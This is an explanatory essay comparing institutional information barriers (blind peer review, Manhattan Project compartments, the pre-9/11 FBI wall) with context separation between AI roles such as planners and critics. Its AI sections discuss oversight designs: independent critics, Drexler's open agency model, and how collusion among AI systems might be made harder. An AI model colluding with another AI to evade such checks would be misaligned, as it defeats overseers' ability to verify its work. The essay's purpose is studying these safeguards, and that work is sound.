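# Information barriers in institutions and in AI systems with separated roles

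## What information barriers are and why AI roles might be given them

An information barrier is a rule or mechanism that keeps specific information from specific people within an organisation, or from specific parts of an AI system. Journals hide authors' names from reviewers, intelligence services show secret files only to staff who need them for their work, and banks keep their traders from learning what the lending staff know. Some AI developers now similarly divide a job among several runs of a language model and give each run only part of the information.

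Peer review is one example of an information barrier. Under the *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, authors must remove anything that identifies them from a submission, including any linked code, and cite their own earlier work as if somebody else had written it, so that reviewers don't know whose paper they are reading. The organisers accept a gap in this barrier, because authors may post the same paper online under their names and NeurIPS only instructs reviewers not to look for it. Coming across a named copy by accident does not count as a conflict of interest.

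Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends a similar step to users of Claude Code, its tool for writing and changing software. Before users treat a task as done, they should have a fresh run of the model review the change. That run receives the diff (the list of lines added and removed) and the criteria for judging it, but not the reasoning that produced the change.

A designer can treat a plan in the same way. Suppose one run of a model, the planner, writes several pages of working and then drafts ten steps for moving a hospital's appointment records to a new database. In the working, it considered a slower but safer method and dropped it. A second run, the critic, receives the ten steps and the hospital's requirements, but not the working. The critic therefore cannot be swayed by the planner's reasons for dropping the safer method, or learn from them if they were good.

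### Four aims

Institutions put up barriers for different purposes, and a barrier that works well for one purpose may be useless for another.

Information barriers are often meant to prevent bias. A reviewer who knows that a paper came from a famous laboratory may read it more kindly, so a conference may use blinding, which means withholding a fact from someone who evaluates the work so that it cannot sway them. Designers have a similar reason to withhold information from language models. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that material from peers in the context affected both the AI agent under evaluation and the AI judge that rated it. Attributing the same material to named people also lowered the quality of the agent's answers, beyond the effect of the material itself.

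A barrier may instead prevent misuse. A bank's traders could profit from what the lending side knows about a client, so the bank separates the two with a Chinese wall, the usual name in law and finance for a barrier between units of one firm whose duties conflict. NeurIPS reviewers must read a paper's ideas to judge them, so the conference restricts use instead of access. Reviewers may not use the ideas, code or results in their own work until these are public and the author has given permission.

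AI designers have a related technique that divides powers as well as knowledge. *L3M* (2026) describes a software framework for AI agents that splits certain jobs between two parties so that neither can complete a harmful action alone. For example, one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and the agent that runs it cannot alter it.

In secret work, information barriers mainly serve to limit disclosure. A compartment is a body of secret information open only to named people whose task requires it. This restriction is useful even when no one is suspected of bias or greed, because each additional person who knows a secret could accidentally reveal it. NeurIPS also limits disclosure by forbidding reviewers to share submissions with outsiders or with any language model that the conference has not approved.

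Finally, a barrier can help keep errors independent. If two reviewers each miss a serious flaw in one paper out of five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the flaw in about one paper out of twenty-five (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they always miss flaws in the same papers, both will miss the flaw in one out of five, and the second reviewer adds nothing. This is a reason to collect judgements before the judges confer. At NeurIPS, reviewers write their own reviews before reading everyone else's at the start of the discussion period. The organisers say they rarely overrule unanimous reviewers, so it matters whether the reviewers reached agreement independently or were persuaded by one colleague.

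An information barrier can serve one aim and fail another. Hiding the author's name may make a reviewer fairer, but it doesn't stop her from stealing the idea. Restricting information to a compartment can keep it secret for decades, but it can also leave a mistaken analyst with no colleague entitled to correct him. The hospital's barrier would serve the first aim but not the third if the critic judged the ten steps without any influence from the planner's reasons but could still read patients' names in the sample data attached to step four.

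Each aim also needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing judgements made with and without the withheld fact can show whether blinding reduces bias. The number of people who know a secret gives some measure of disclosure. Independence can be assessed only over many cases, by comparing who was wrong about what.

### Contexts and roles

A language model produces text in response to the text it receives. In any one run, it can draw only on its parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its context, which is all the text and data it receives for that run. According to Anthropic, the context in Claude Code holds the whole conversation, including every message, every file the model has read and the output of every command.

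Context separation means giving each part of an AI system only some of the system's information. By default, a language model carries nothing over from one context to the next. *Role Architectures*, an essay by the researcher Eric Drexler, makes it a central point that the agents these models simulate usually lack memory beyond the current context, although designers can add long-term storage. It therefore looks simple to keep a fact from such a model by leaving it out of the context.

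AI roles can have separate contexts without an information barrier between them. Anthropic warns that a model's performance degrades as its context fills, and recommends sending large reading tasks to subagents, which are helper runs with their own contexts and permitted tools. This keeps the main conversation short, and the main run is still allowed to learn what the subagent read.

A role is a function in an AI system, such as planning, criticising or executing, with its own instructions, inputs and permitted outputs. *LLM-Cave* (2025), which tests language models in a game set in a cave with hidden pits, pairs a planner with a critic. The planner proposes the next move. The critic receives the current observation and the proposed move, then returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 and, if it can suggest one, a better move.

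A system can also separate roles without restricting the information that passes between them. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a planner is instructed to outline a solution without giving the final answer, a critic to assess the outline, and a refiner to improve it. The system passes the plan to the critic as part of the model's internal numerical state instead of as text, so that the roles can share more information than words allow.

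### Drexler's open agency model

Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed the open agency model as an alternative to a picture common in AI safety research. In that picture a single powerful agent has its own goals, makes its own plans, perhaps in secret, and carries them out. Drexler divides the work instead:

1. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose many different plans, most of which go unused.
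2. Critics, which should be diverse and independent, compare and evaluate the plans.
3. Human beings choose, with the help of AI-written evaluations and explanations.
4. Task-oriented agents act on the chosen plan in small steps, under a budget and a schedule.

Monitoring then guides revisions to the plan as results come in. Drexler expects two safety benefits. First, a plan has to be written out so that other parts of the system can use it, which opens it to inspection and gives reviewers good reason to reject it if it is badly explained. Second, little depends on any single proposal or action, so the system can tolerate models that only usually do what people intend.

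He points out in *Role Architectures* that every large undertaking has involved people in roles of this kind. But his model describes the roles without specifying which systems should fill them. One highly capable model could fill every role, and similar roles may need only different prompts. So a planner and its "independent" critic may be the same model reading different instructions, which has no equivalent among the staff of human organisations.

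Drexler gives some support to having a critic judge plans without seeing the planner's reasoning, though he does not say that a critic must never see it. In a comment on the model, he wrote that being able to interpret proposals is important, while understanding the processes that develop them is less so.

### Isolation and independence

Two parties are isolated if they don't communicate, and their errors are independent if an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Two pupils in separate rooms are isolated, but if both learned from the same faulty textbook, they will get the same question wrong. Isolated runs of a language model can also share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the errors in two separate answers from one model on rough numerical estimates, where 1 would mean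 that the errors rose and fell exactly together.

People who write about AI review often use "independent" for both properties. Slides for a course at the University of Texas at Austin recommend reviewing code in a fresh context, which they call "useful because it is independent". By this they mean that the reviewer has no sunk cost or prior approval, so the word describes a reviewer without a history. Other slides from UT Austin separate two problems: the builder's own diagnosis anchors its second look, which is remedied by starting fresh, and models of one family share blind spots, which is remedied by using a different model.

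Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, further divides independence into four kinds. A reviewer has context independence if it cannot see the conversation that produced the work, temporal independence if it has no memory of earlier rounds of review, structural independence if it is not subordinate to the producer, and model independence if it is a different model. Song expresses context independence as the difference between P(findings | artifact), the chance of each finding given the finished work alone, and P(findings | artifact, G), the chance when the reviewer also has G, the transcript of the conversation.

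This notation describes what goes into the review, but not whether the reviewer will be wrong about the same things as the producer. Song warns that even using a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

### The argument for carrying barriers over to AI

An earlier preprint, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), argues most directly for applying institutional review practices to AI. It argues that code review, peer review and editorial review exist because creators are biased towards their own work, and that the same principle should hold for language models "with 'different person' replaced by 'different session.'" It proposes fresh-session review, in which a model sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. The user extracts the finished work, opens a new session with the work and a standard list of questions, and uses the findings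 in a revision.

Song expects this to help because the new session contains no earlier decisions for the model to justify, and the review prompt does not tell the model that it is reading its own work. The model also has far less text to process, roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) compared with the 50,000 or more that a long production session may have accumulated.

In some respects, information barriers seem easier to maintain between AI roles than between people. An editor who has heard an author's excuses cannot forget them at will, whereas a new AI session has no memory of the last one. Drexler similarly argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion becomes harder as the parties' knowledge, situations and roles become more different, and that designers can arrange such differences more easily among AI systems than among people.

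Set out in full, the argument for transfer needs five premises.

1. In institutions, withholding information makes judgements fairer or more independent. This is a claim about people. If reviewers decide much the same whether or not they know the authors' names, there is less to carry over.
2. What is withheld does not get through. A leak occurs when withheld information reaches the party it was withheld from, through any channel. Colleagues talk; AI roles may read the same files. Claude Code, for instance, loads a file of standing instructions at the start of every conversation, and a remark saved there by one session will reach the next.
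3. The other party cannot work it out from what it is shown. Inference of this kind needs no leak. A reviewer may guess the author from the subject and the reference list, and a critic may reconstruct a planner's reasons from an odd choice in step six.
4. Nothing else makes the separated parties err together. They might share a training, a source document or a badly worded instruction, or they might be the same model.
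5. Each role still sees enough to do its task, and someone can judge the whole. The hospital's critic cannot find a missing requirement if nobody gives it the requirements. If separate executors each receive one step, one of them may make a temporary copy of the records and another may open the server to outside contractors, and each step will look harmless to the executor that performs it. Somebody has to make a whole-plan judgement, an assessment of what all the steps amount to together.

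The conclusion is that separating contexts gives AI roles independence comparable to what barriers give people.

Premises 2 and 3 establish only that one party does not know something. Premise 4 is needed to conclude that the parties do not err together, because parties can be isolated without being independent. Premises 2 and 3 also matter when the reviewers are human. If most reviewers in a blinding trial had guessed the authors' names, a finding that blinding made no difference would be weak evidence about the effect of not knowing the names.

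A designer who wants to count the critic's approval as a second opinion needs all five premises. A designer who only wants to keep patients' names from the critic can do without premise 4, because the patients' privacy doesn't depend on whether the critic and the planner make the same mistakes. The following sections test the premises one at a time, starting with peer review, where researchers have compared judgements made with and without the author's name.

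## Hiding authors from peer reviewers

Peer review allows a direct test of premise 1, the claim that withholding information makes people's judgements fairer or more independent. Some journals and conferences have shown papers to reviewers with and without the authors' names, and researchers have compared the verdicts.

### Who knows what, and when

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review hides authors and reviewers from each other. Triple-blind review also hides the authors from the editor who handles the paper.

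Double-blind review hides authors' names only from reviewers, so it does nothing about an editor's own bias. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied 57 journals of IOP Publishing, a large physics publisher. Editors there see the names whether or not review is double-blind, and they rejected about 40% of submissions before any reviewer read them.

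In the 1950s the *American Sociological Review* began asking authors to put their names on a detachable cover page so that the names could be hidden from reviewers, according to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*. Conferences such as NeurIPS now also make authors remove identifying clues from the text.

Venues differ in how strictly they enforce anonymity and when they end it. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2018) describes three software conferences held in 2016. ASE rejected papers with names on the first page but tolerated accidental clues further in, and it told reviewers the names as soon as they had submitted a first review. OOPSLA asked authors who had carelessly revealed their identities to correct their papers, and it disclosed the names before the committee met. PLDI rejected any paper that revealed who wrote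 it, and it disclosed names only after all decisions, and only for accepted papers.

Thorough anonymisation takes a lot of work. Smirnova and colleagues cite a team that needed two to eight hours to remove identifying clues from each grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, and another two to four hours to check the result. At IOP journals where anonymisation was compulsory, about half of the manuscripts arrived with some identifying material. The publisher estimated that full enforcement would take 1,878 hours of editorial time a year.

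### Does the name change the verdict?

The case for blinding assumes that an author's name changes how reviewers judge a paper, and that removing the name from the manuscript removes this effect. Acceptance rates alone cannot show whether this is true, because famous authors may write better papers. Researchers need to compare reviews of the same paper under different names, or account for the paper's quality in some other way.

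Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran such an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups, one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, and calculated whether the other group favoured certain authors more than that quality would predict.

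When reviewers could see who wrote a paper, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive verdict by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. For a paper with a 25% chance of a positive verdict, multiplying the odds by 1.63 would raise that chance to about 35%. Average scores did not differ significantly between reviewers who saw the names and those who didn't, so the names affected which papers reviewers favored more than how generous reviewers were overall.

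This experiment has some weaknesses. Reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in the papers they received. The measure of quality was also rough, because two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers on average, the measure would miss some of that extra quality, which would then be counted as an effect of seeing their names. *The role of author identities in peer review* refers readers to published concerns about the design and methods. Tomkins and colleagues also ended the experiment before the reviewers' discussion, so it cannot show how many acceptances would have changed.

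In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institution. A finance journal invited about 3,300 people to review it and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. Reviewers could not find the authors by searching, because the paper had never appeared online or at a conference.

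Among reviewers whose invitation named no author, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Inoua's name, 48% when it carried no name and 23% when it carried Smith's. Smith's name also improved the ratings on narrower questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions.

The unknown author's disadvantage partly depended on how the journal recruited reviewers. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. With that self-selection included, his disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. The experiment compared a laureate with a near-unknown, so an ordinary well-known professor might gain much less from being named.

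Smirnova and colleagues studied anonymisation on a much larger scale, using 156,015 submissions to IOP Publishing journals. Between November 2020 and December 2021, 49 of the publisher's 57 journals began encouraging authors to anonymise their manuscripts, without checking whether they had. Because the journals switched in different months, the team could compare changes at journals that had switched with changes over the same period at journals that had not. They grouped first authors by how often other researchers had cited them.

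| Citations of the first author | Change in positive first-round reviews | Change in acceptance after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| More than 100 | −1.0 (not significant) | −2.2 (not significant) |

The policy had no significant effect on editors' initial decisions, as one would expect if hiding names from reviewers caused the other changes. The effects in the table are diluted because authors anonymised only 22% of submissions under the new policy. For uncited authors who did anonymise, the researchers estimate that positive reviews rose by 9 points and acceptance by 19 points. These estimates assume that the policy affected verdicts only through anonymisation. The researchers found no sign that the policy changed who submitted or reviewed, which supports this assumption, but they could match only about half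 of the lead authors to citation records.

None of this proves that reviewers judge more accurately when authors are anonymous. A reviewer who cannot check every step of a paper might reasonably give some weight to the author's record, and Tomkins and colleagues accept that names may sometimes help reviewers judge better. Fairness is a stronger argument for blinding, since equally good work should receive the same verdict whoever wrote it.

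### Why the results conflict

Other studies have found smaller effects, or effects in a different direction. Tim Pleskac and colleagues compared anonymous and non-anonymous review at the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), a summary of their study, reports that anonymous review reduced disparities for Asian first authors, but women and early-career applicants scored slightly worse. The researchers still recommended anonymous review, and suggested a lottery among the best submissions because reviewers disagreed so much.

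In an older experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors from the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well under both. Authors from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names. At IOP, authors in the middle group also did worse under anonymity, but those in the bottom group did better, which Blank did not find. The two studies measured different things, since an uncited author may work at a famous university.

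Some of the disagreement comes from weak designs. After the journal *Behavioral Ecology* adopted double-blind review in 2001, one team found more papers with women as first authors and attributed the rise to the change. Other researchers pointed out that comparable journals had seen a similar rise without changing their review policies. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* also reports no evidence that female authorship increased relative to four single-blind journals. Two analyses of the same data from SIGMOD, a database conference, disagreed about whether double-blind review had affected senior authors' success, because they used different statistical tests.

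Better experiments are hard to arrange because authors usually may not submit one paper to two venues at once, and organisers are reluctant to experiment with decisions that affect careers. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* gives these as reasons why controlled studies are few and often limited to one journal or conference. The bias itself may also differ between settings. *The present and future of peer review* describes it as highly sensitive to context, and reviewers in a field where everybody knows the leading laboratories may well react to names differently from reviewers in a field where few people do.

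Disagreement among reviewers makes any effect of names harder to detect. According to Pleskac, variation between reviewers was by far the largest effect his team measured, whether or not the reviews were anonymous. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS sent some papers through two parallel committees, and its results implied that a second round of selection would accept only 38–64% of the same papers. Even without prestige bias, an author's chances still depend heavily on which reviewers she gets.

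These studies mostly concern fairness, which is only half of premise 1. Hiding names could also make reviewers' errors more independent, because two reviewers who admire the same author may both overrate her paper. Tomkins and colleagues mention a version of this argument, but Pleskac and colleagues found little difference in reliability between reviews with authors' names hidden and reviews with them shown. Evidence from peer review therefore gives much less support for separating AI roles to make their errors independent than for shielding a judge from a prestigious name.

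### How reviewers learn the names anyway

Reviewers may infer who wrote a paper from its content or find out through a leak. To measure how often reviewers identify an author, Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at the three software conferences to name one if they thought they knew.

Between 74% and 90% of reviews, depending on the conference, contained no correct guess about who wrote the paper. Most reviewers did not guess. Those who did were right 72% of the time at ASE, 74% at PLDI and 85% at OOPSLA. Reviewers who called themselves experts on the topic guessed more often than the others, but in general no more accurately.

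Anonymity failed for a larger share of papers than of reviews, because each paper had at least three reviewers. At least one reviewer correctly identified an author of 25% of the papers at ASE, 50% at OOPSLA and 56% at PLDI. If that reviewer argues for the paper in a discussion, the author's name can affect the outcome even though the other reviewers never learn it.

The question itself may have prompted some reviewers to think about authorship, and others may have kept their suspicions to themselves. Le Goues and colleagues also disclose that they all support double-blind review. Their results roughly agree with those from a midsized surgical journal, where a secretary removed the names. In *Efficiency of Author Anonymization in Peer Review*, Heinemann, Boening and colleagues report that at least one reviewer had an idea of the origin of 30% of 1,735 manuscripts, and that only 7.6% of those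 guesses were wrong. The most common reason for these guesses was faulty anonymisation, followed by the references and familiarity with the work. Better editing could prevent faulty anonymisation but would do little to stop reviewers from recognising work they already know.

Preprints, which are papers posted online before review, make leaks easier because a reviewer searching for related work may find the same paper with the names on it. *Emerging trends in peer review* reports that the American Economic Association abandoned double-blind review in 2011, partly because of cost and partly because search engines had made authors too easy to identify. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for authors' identities. Huber and colleagues defend imperfect anonymity because an anonymised manuscript at least lets a reviewer remain ignorant of who wrote it.

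Many machine-learning conferences, including ICLR, one of the largest, run their reviewing on a website called OpenReview. On 27 November 2025 ICLR learned that a flaw in the site let outsiders obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions). OpenReview fixed the flaw within about an hour, but somebody had already collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers. ACL, which runs conferences on language technology, and NeurIPS confirmed that the exposure extended beyond ICLR.

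Most of the harm that ICLR describes came from exposing reviewers, not authors. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and some authors and reviewers apparently tried to collude. One person posted comments on 600 papers to identify their reviewers. The same barrier had protected authors from bias and reviewers from pressure, so both groups lost their protection when it failed.

ICLR could not make people forget what they had read, so it went back to judgements from before the leak. It froze the discussion, restored the reviews to their state at the start of the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair. ICLR later dated the flaw to the start of that period, three weeks before the mass collection of names, so the restored reviews predated the flaw. ICLR also found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, although this overall pattern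 could conceal improper influence on individual papers.

In January 2026 an attacker breached another reviewing site, HotCRP, and downloaded about 500 unpublished papers submitted to a conference. But its *Security notice 202601* (2026) states that the attacker could not obtain authors' or reviewers' identities, so the blinding remained largely intact.

### When the blind fails mostly for famous authors

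How much bias remains after names are hidden depends on whose papers the reviewers recognise, as well as how often they guess correctly. Suppose a conference receives 100 equally good papers, 10 by famous authors and 90 by unknown ones, and its reviewers behave like those in the experiment by Huber and colleagues. With names visible, they would reject 23% of the famous authors' papers and 65% of the others, a gap of 42 percentage points. With no names, they would reject 48% of both.

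Suppose anonymity fails for 10 of the 100 papers. If it fails at random, reviewers identify one famous author and nine unknown ones. The average rejection rates become 45.5% for the famous authors and 49.7% for the unknown ones, so the gap shrinks to about 4 points. If reviewers instead recognise all 10 famous authors and nobody else, they reject 23% of the famous authors' papers and 48% of the rest, which leaves a gap of 25 points. In both cases the organisers could truthfully report that 90% of papers stayed anonymous.

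There are good reasons to expect the second kind of failure. Reviewers are more likely to have heard a famous author speak or to know what her laboratory is working on, and no one can disguise work on a large, well-known system. Programs that try to identify authors also do better with prolific ones, as a later section describes. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of all the guesses, so recognition was uneven.

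That unevenness may not depend on how famous the authors are, however. Le Goues and colleagues do not report guess rates for famous and unknown authors separately. They did find that OOPSLA and PLDI accepted papers with at least one correct guess more often than papers with no guesses. Recognition may have helped the paper, well-known authors may have written better papers, or reviewers may have been more willing to attribute a good paper to someone they knew of. PLDI also accepted papers with only wrong guesses more often than papers with none, which fits the last explanation. A wrong guess could also bias a reviewer if she credits the paper to somebody she admires.

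The surgical journal shows that such figures can mislead. By its own counts, it accepted 223 of the 525 manuscripts whose origin a reviewer thought he knew (42%) and 426 of the 1,210 that stayed anonymous (35%). Heinemann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anonymous manuscripts had the higher acceptance rate, because they made up 426 of the 649 accepted. But far more manuscripts had stayed anonymous to begin with.

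Where anonymity is voluntary, authors can choose to let reviewers know who they are, so blinding can fail selectively. When the publisher of *Nature* offered authors double-blind review, 13% of those from the least prestigious institutions chose it, compared with 4% from the most prestigious. At IOP, the odds of anonymising were about 31% lower for a highly cited author than for an uncited one.

If famous authors usually sign their papers, reviewers who know this can infer that an anonymous paper probably comes from somebody obscure, and may judge it accordingly. Smirnova and colleagues think this did not happen to any great extent at IOP, because uncited authors gained from the policy and highly cited authors still made 19% of their submissions anonymously. They warn, though, that publicity about the advantage of a famous name could persuade more famous authors to sign their papers, which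 would shrink the benefit to everybody else.

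## Need-to-know rules in secret work

Reviewers often learn an author's name without trying. Secret work is a harder test of premise 2, the claim that withheld information does not reach the people it is withheld from, because spies deliberately seek it out. But governments also have stronger means of protection than journals do. They can investigate people's backgrounds, open their letters and prosecute those who leak secrets.

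### Clearance, need to know and compartments

Anyone who wants to read a secret US government document must meet two main conditions. She must hold a clearance, which means an agency has investigated her background and decided to trust her with secrets. She must also have a need to know, which means someone who controls the document has decided that her official work requires it. A submarine engineer's clearance therefore does not entitle her to browse reports from spies abroad. According to the IT Law Wiki, agencies can waive need to know for a few groups, including former presidents and historical researchers.

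A compartment adds a list of named people. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, kept such lists for its outlying technical areas. Guards admitted only people whose names and badge numbers were listed, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. A list leaves less to the guard's discretion, and investigators can use it after a leak to decide whom to question. In the 1970s the Bell–LaPadula model, which a later section explains, turned clearances and compartments into rules that a computer could enforce.

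Need-to-know rules limit how much one disloyal or careless person can give away. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees and ten secrets, and each employee independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking everything she knows. If everybody knows all ten secrets, each secret has about a 63% chance of leaking. If the agency confines each secret to a separate group of 100 people, that chance falls to about 10%. The agency is just as likely to employ a leaker, but each leaker now gives away one secret instead of ten.

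Success at keeping secrets is not evidence for premise 1, because it does not show that the people inside a compartment judge more fairly or independently. Compartments may even make judgement worse, as a later section discusses in connection with the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, wanted each of them to understand his own part thoroughly and nothing more, according to a memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025). Supervisors told workers only what their jobs required, and workers could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. The Nuclear Museum adds that nobody could travel between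 sites without Groves's permission.

The rule kept many of the project's scientists from officially knowing its purpose, but according to PBS, some had worked out by 1945 that they were building an atomic bomb. They could infer this from what they saw of their own work, without a leak.

Los Alamos relaxed the rule for its scientists. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that they could not solve the hardest problems without exchanging ideas. In June 1943 he gave anyone access to written material if having it would help them work more effectively or protect secrets more easily. He also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists from different groups heard about one another's work. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes the policy as an attempt at a middle ground between the complete exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's strict separation.

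Groves complained that the colloquium revealed too much about the project as a whole. He and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and engineering details at the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, although the Department of Energy says this information was vital to Los Alamos. In return for free discussion inside the laboratory, Los Alamos accepted fences, censored mail and severe limits on travel.

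Information leaked from the Manhattan Project constantly, mostly through carelessness. The project's official history records more than 1,500 investigations of leaks and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In one case, Protestant ministers in the South had preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

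These figures include only the lapses that somebody noticed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed detailed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, and the authorities did not identify him until several years after the war. He learned valuable secrets through his ordinary duties in the theoretical division and the laboratory's open discussions, so he did not have to break into anybody else's compartment.

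Need-to-know rules can therefore work as intended and still permit a disastrous leak. A machine operator at Oak Ridge who understood only her own dials could not have betrayed the bomb's design. But some people had to know the design to build the weapon, and the project had only clearances and surveillance to guard against leaks from them. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, but Hall's material helped confirm what Fuchs had supplied.

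Clearance also depended on how much the project needed a person. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that the project was short of trained scientists and weighed each doubtful person's risk against his usefulness. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the Communist Party. The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared because he considered him essential to the project. Oppenheimer became a successful director, but the decision shows how far an urgent task could weaken clearance standards.

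### Staff who maintain the systems

In the example with ten secrets, no employee belonged to every group. But modern agencies keep their secrets on computer networks, and the people who maintain a network may be able to open files they do not need for their work.

Edward Snowden worked as a systems administrator for contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents. A review by the House Intelligence Committee, which published a summary in 2016, estimated that he had removed about 1.5 million documents and found that he had used his administrator's access to search colleagues' network drives. The committee was strongly hostile to Snowden, and he and his supporters dispute parts of its account, but not that his technical work gave him unusually wide access.

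Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted secret documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group, and the leak became widely known in April 2023. Later that year, the Air Force Inspector General reported that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some had failed to report it properly. The unit had also invited technical staff to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General criticised these briefings for giving staff more secret information than they needed for that purpose and for making it unclear who had a need to know.

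Both men held clearances, and their computers let them open material that the written rule barred them from seeing. The rule therefore depended on their restraint and on colleagues who noticed and reported a breach. An AI system with separate contexts can have a similar weak point. The hospital's planner and critic may each receive only part of the information, but the program that assembles their contexts handles all of it, so a mistake there can defeat every restriction at once.

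### How a limit on prosecutors became a wall

A barrier can also fail by blocking information it should let through. Before September 2001, such a barrier developed between intelligence and criminal investigators in the FBI.

The FBI conducts both criminal and intelligence investigations. In a criminal case it needs an ordinary warrant, but to watch suspected foreign agents or international terrorists it can apply to a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Judges interpreted the act as allowing this surveillance only if its primary purpose was to gather foreign intelligence. Otherwise, prosecutors might have used it to avoid the stricter requirements for a criminal warrant. The FBI had a record of unlawful wiretaps and of spying on political figures, including Martin Luther King, so misuse was a reasonable fear.

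In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contacts between FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors. Grewe's *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004), a study for the 9/11 Commission, explains that the procedures limited the advice prosecutors could give, so that they would not end up directing the surveillance, but did not ban sharing in any circumstances. The Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004) describes how practice became much stricter.

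| Information | What the 1995 procedures required | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a serious federal crime, from intelligence agents to prosecutors | Agents had to share it | Agents first asked a Justice Department office, which usually advised against sharing |
| Intelligence, from one FBI agent to another | No restriction | Many agents believed that they could not share it with criminal investigators |
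| Reports from the CIA and the NSA | No restriction | Reports often failed to reach criminal investigators |

The Justice Department office in the table, the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, presented the FBI's applications to the FISA court. In 1994 its head proposed that all intelligence shared with prosecutors go through his office, and suggested a "Chinese wall" between FBI agents. The 1995 procedures included neither idea, but the office took control of the sharing anyway and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if it could not regulate what prosecutors received. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers, and agents who shared too little faced no comparable risk.

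Officials noticed the problem but did not fix it. In 1997 a working group considered asking Reno to reaffirm her rules, but decided there was little point in a memorandum that only repeated them. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 each found that investigators were not sharing information as the procedures intended.

By 2001 the wall was the result of court restrictions as well as misunderstanding. From December 1999 the FISA court restricted sharing of material from certain surveillance related to Osama bin Laden, and in late 2000 it made everyone who saw FISA material sign a form acknowledging the limits on sharing it. A former official writing for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, blames the court's aggressive enforcement for much of the damage and complains that the 9/11 Commission did not highlight it. Attorney General John Ashcroft had blamed the 1995 procedures, but the Commission's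 staff rejected his account as inaccurate, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Grewe's study, which covers the court's restrictions in detail, supports a mixed explanation in which officials first exaggerated a modest rule and the court then imposed a stricter one.

### What failed to reach the investigators

The 9/11 Commission traced the consequences of need-to-know rules in the case of Khalid al Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers. The CIA had watched him attend a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. A year later, an informant identified another man in a photograph from that meeting as a leader of the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. The identification made Mihdhar look much more suspicious, but the CIA recorded it in internal reports that the FBI's Cole investigators could not see.

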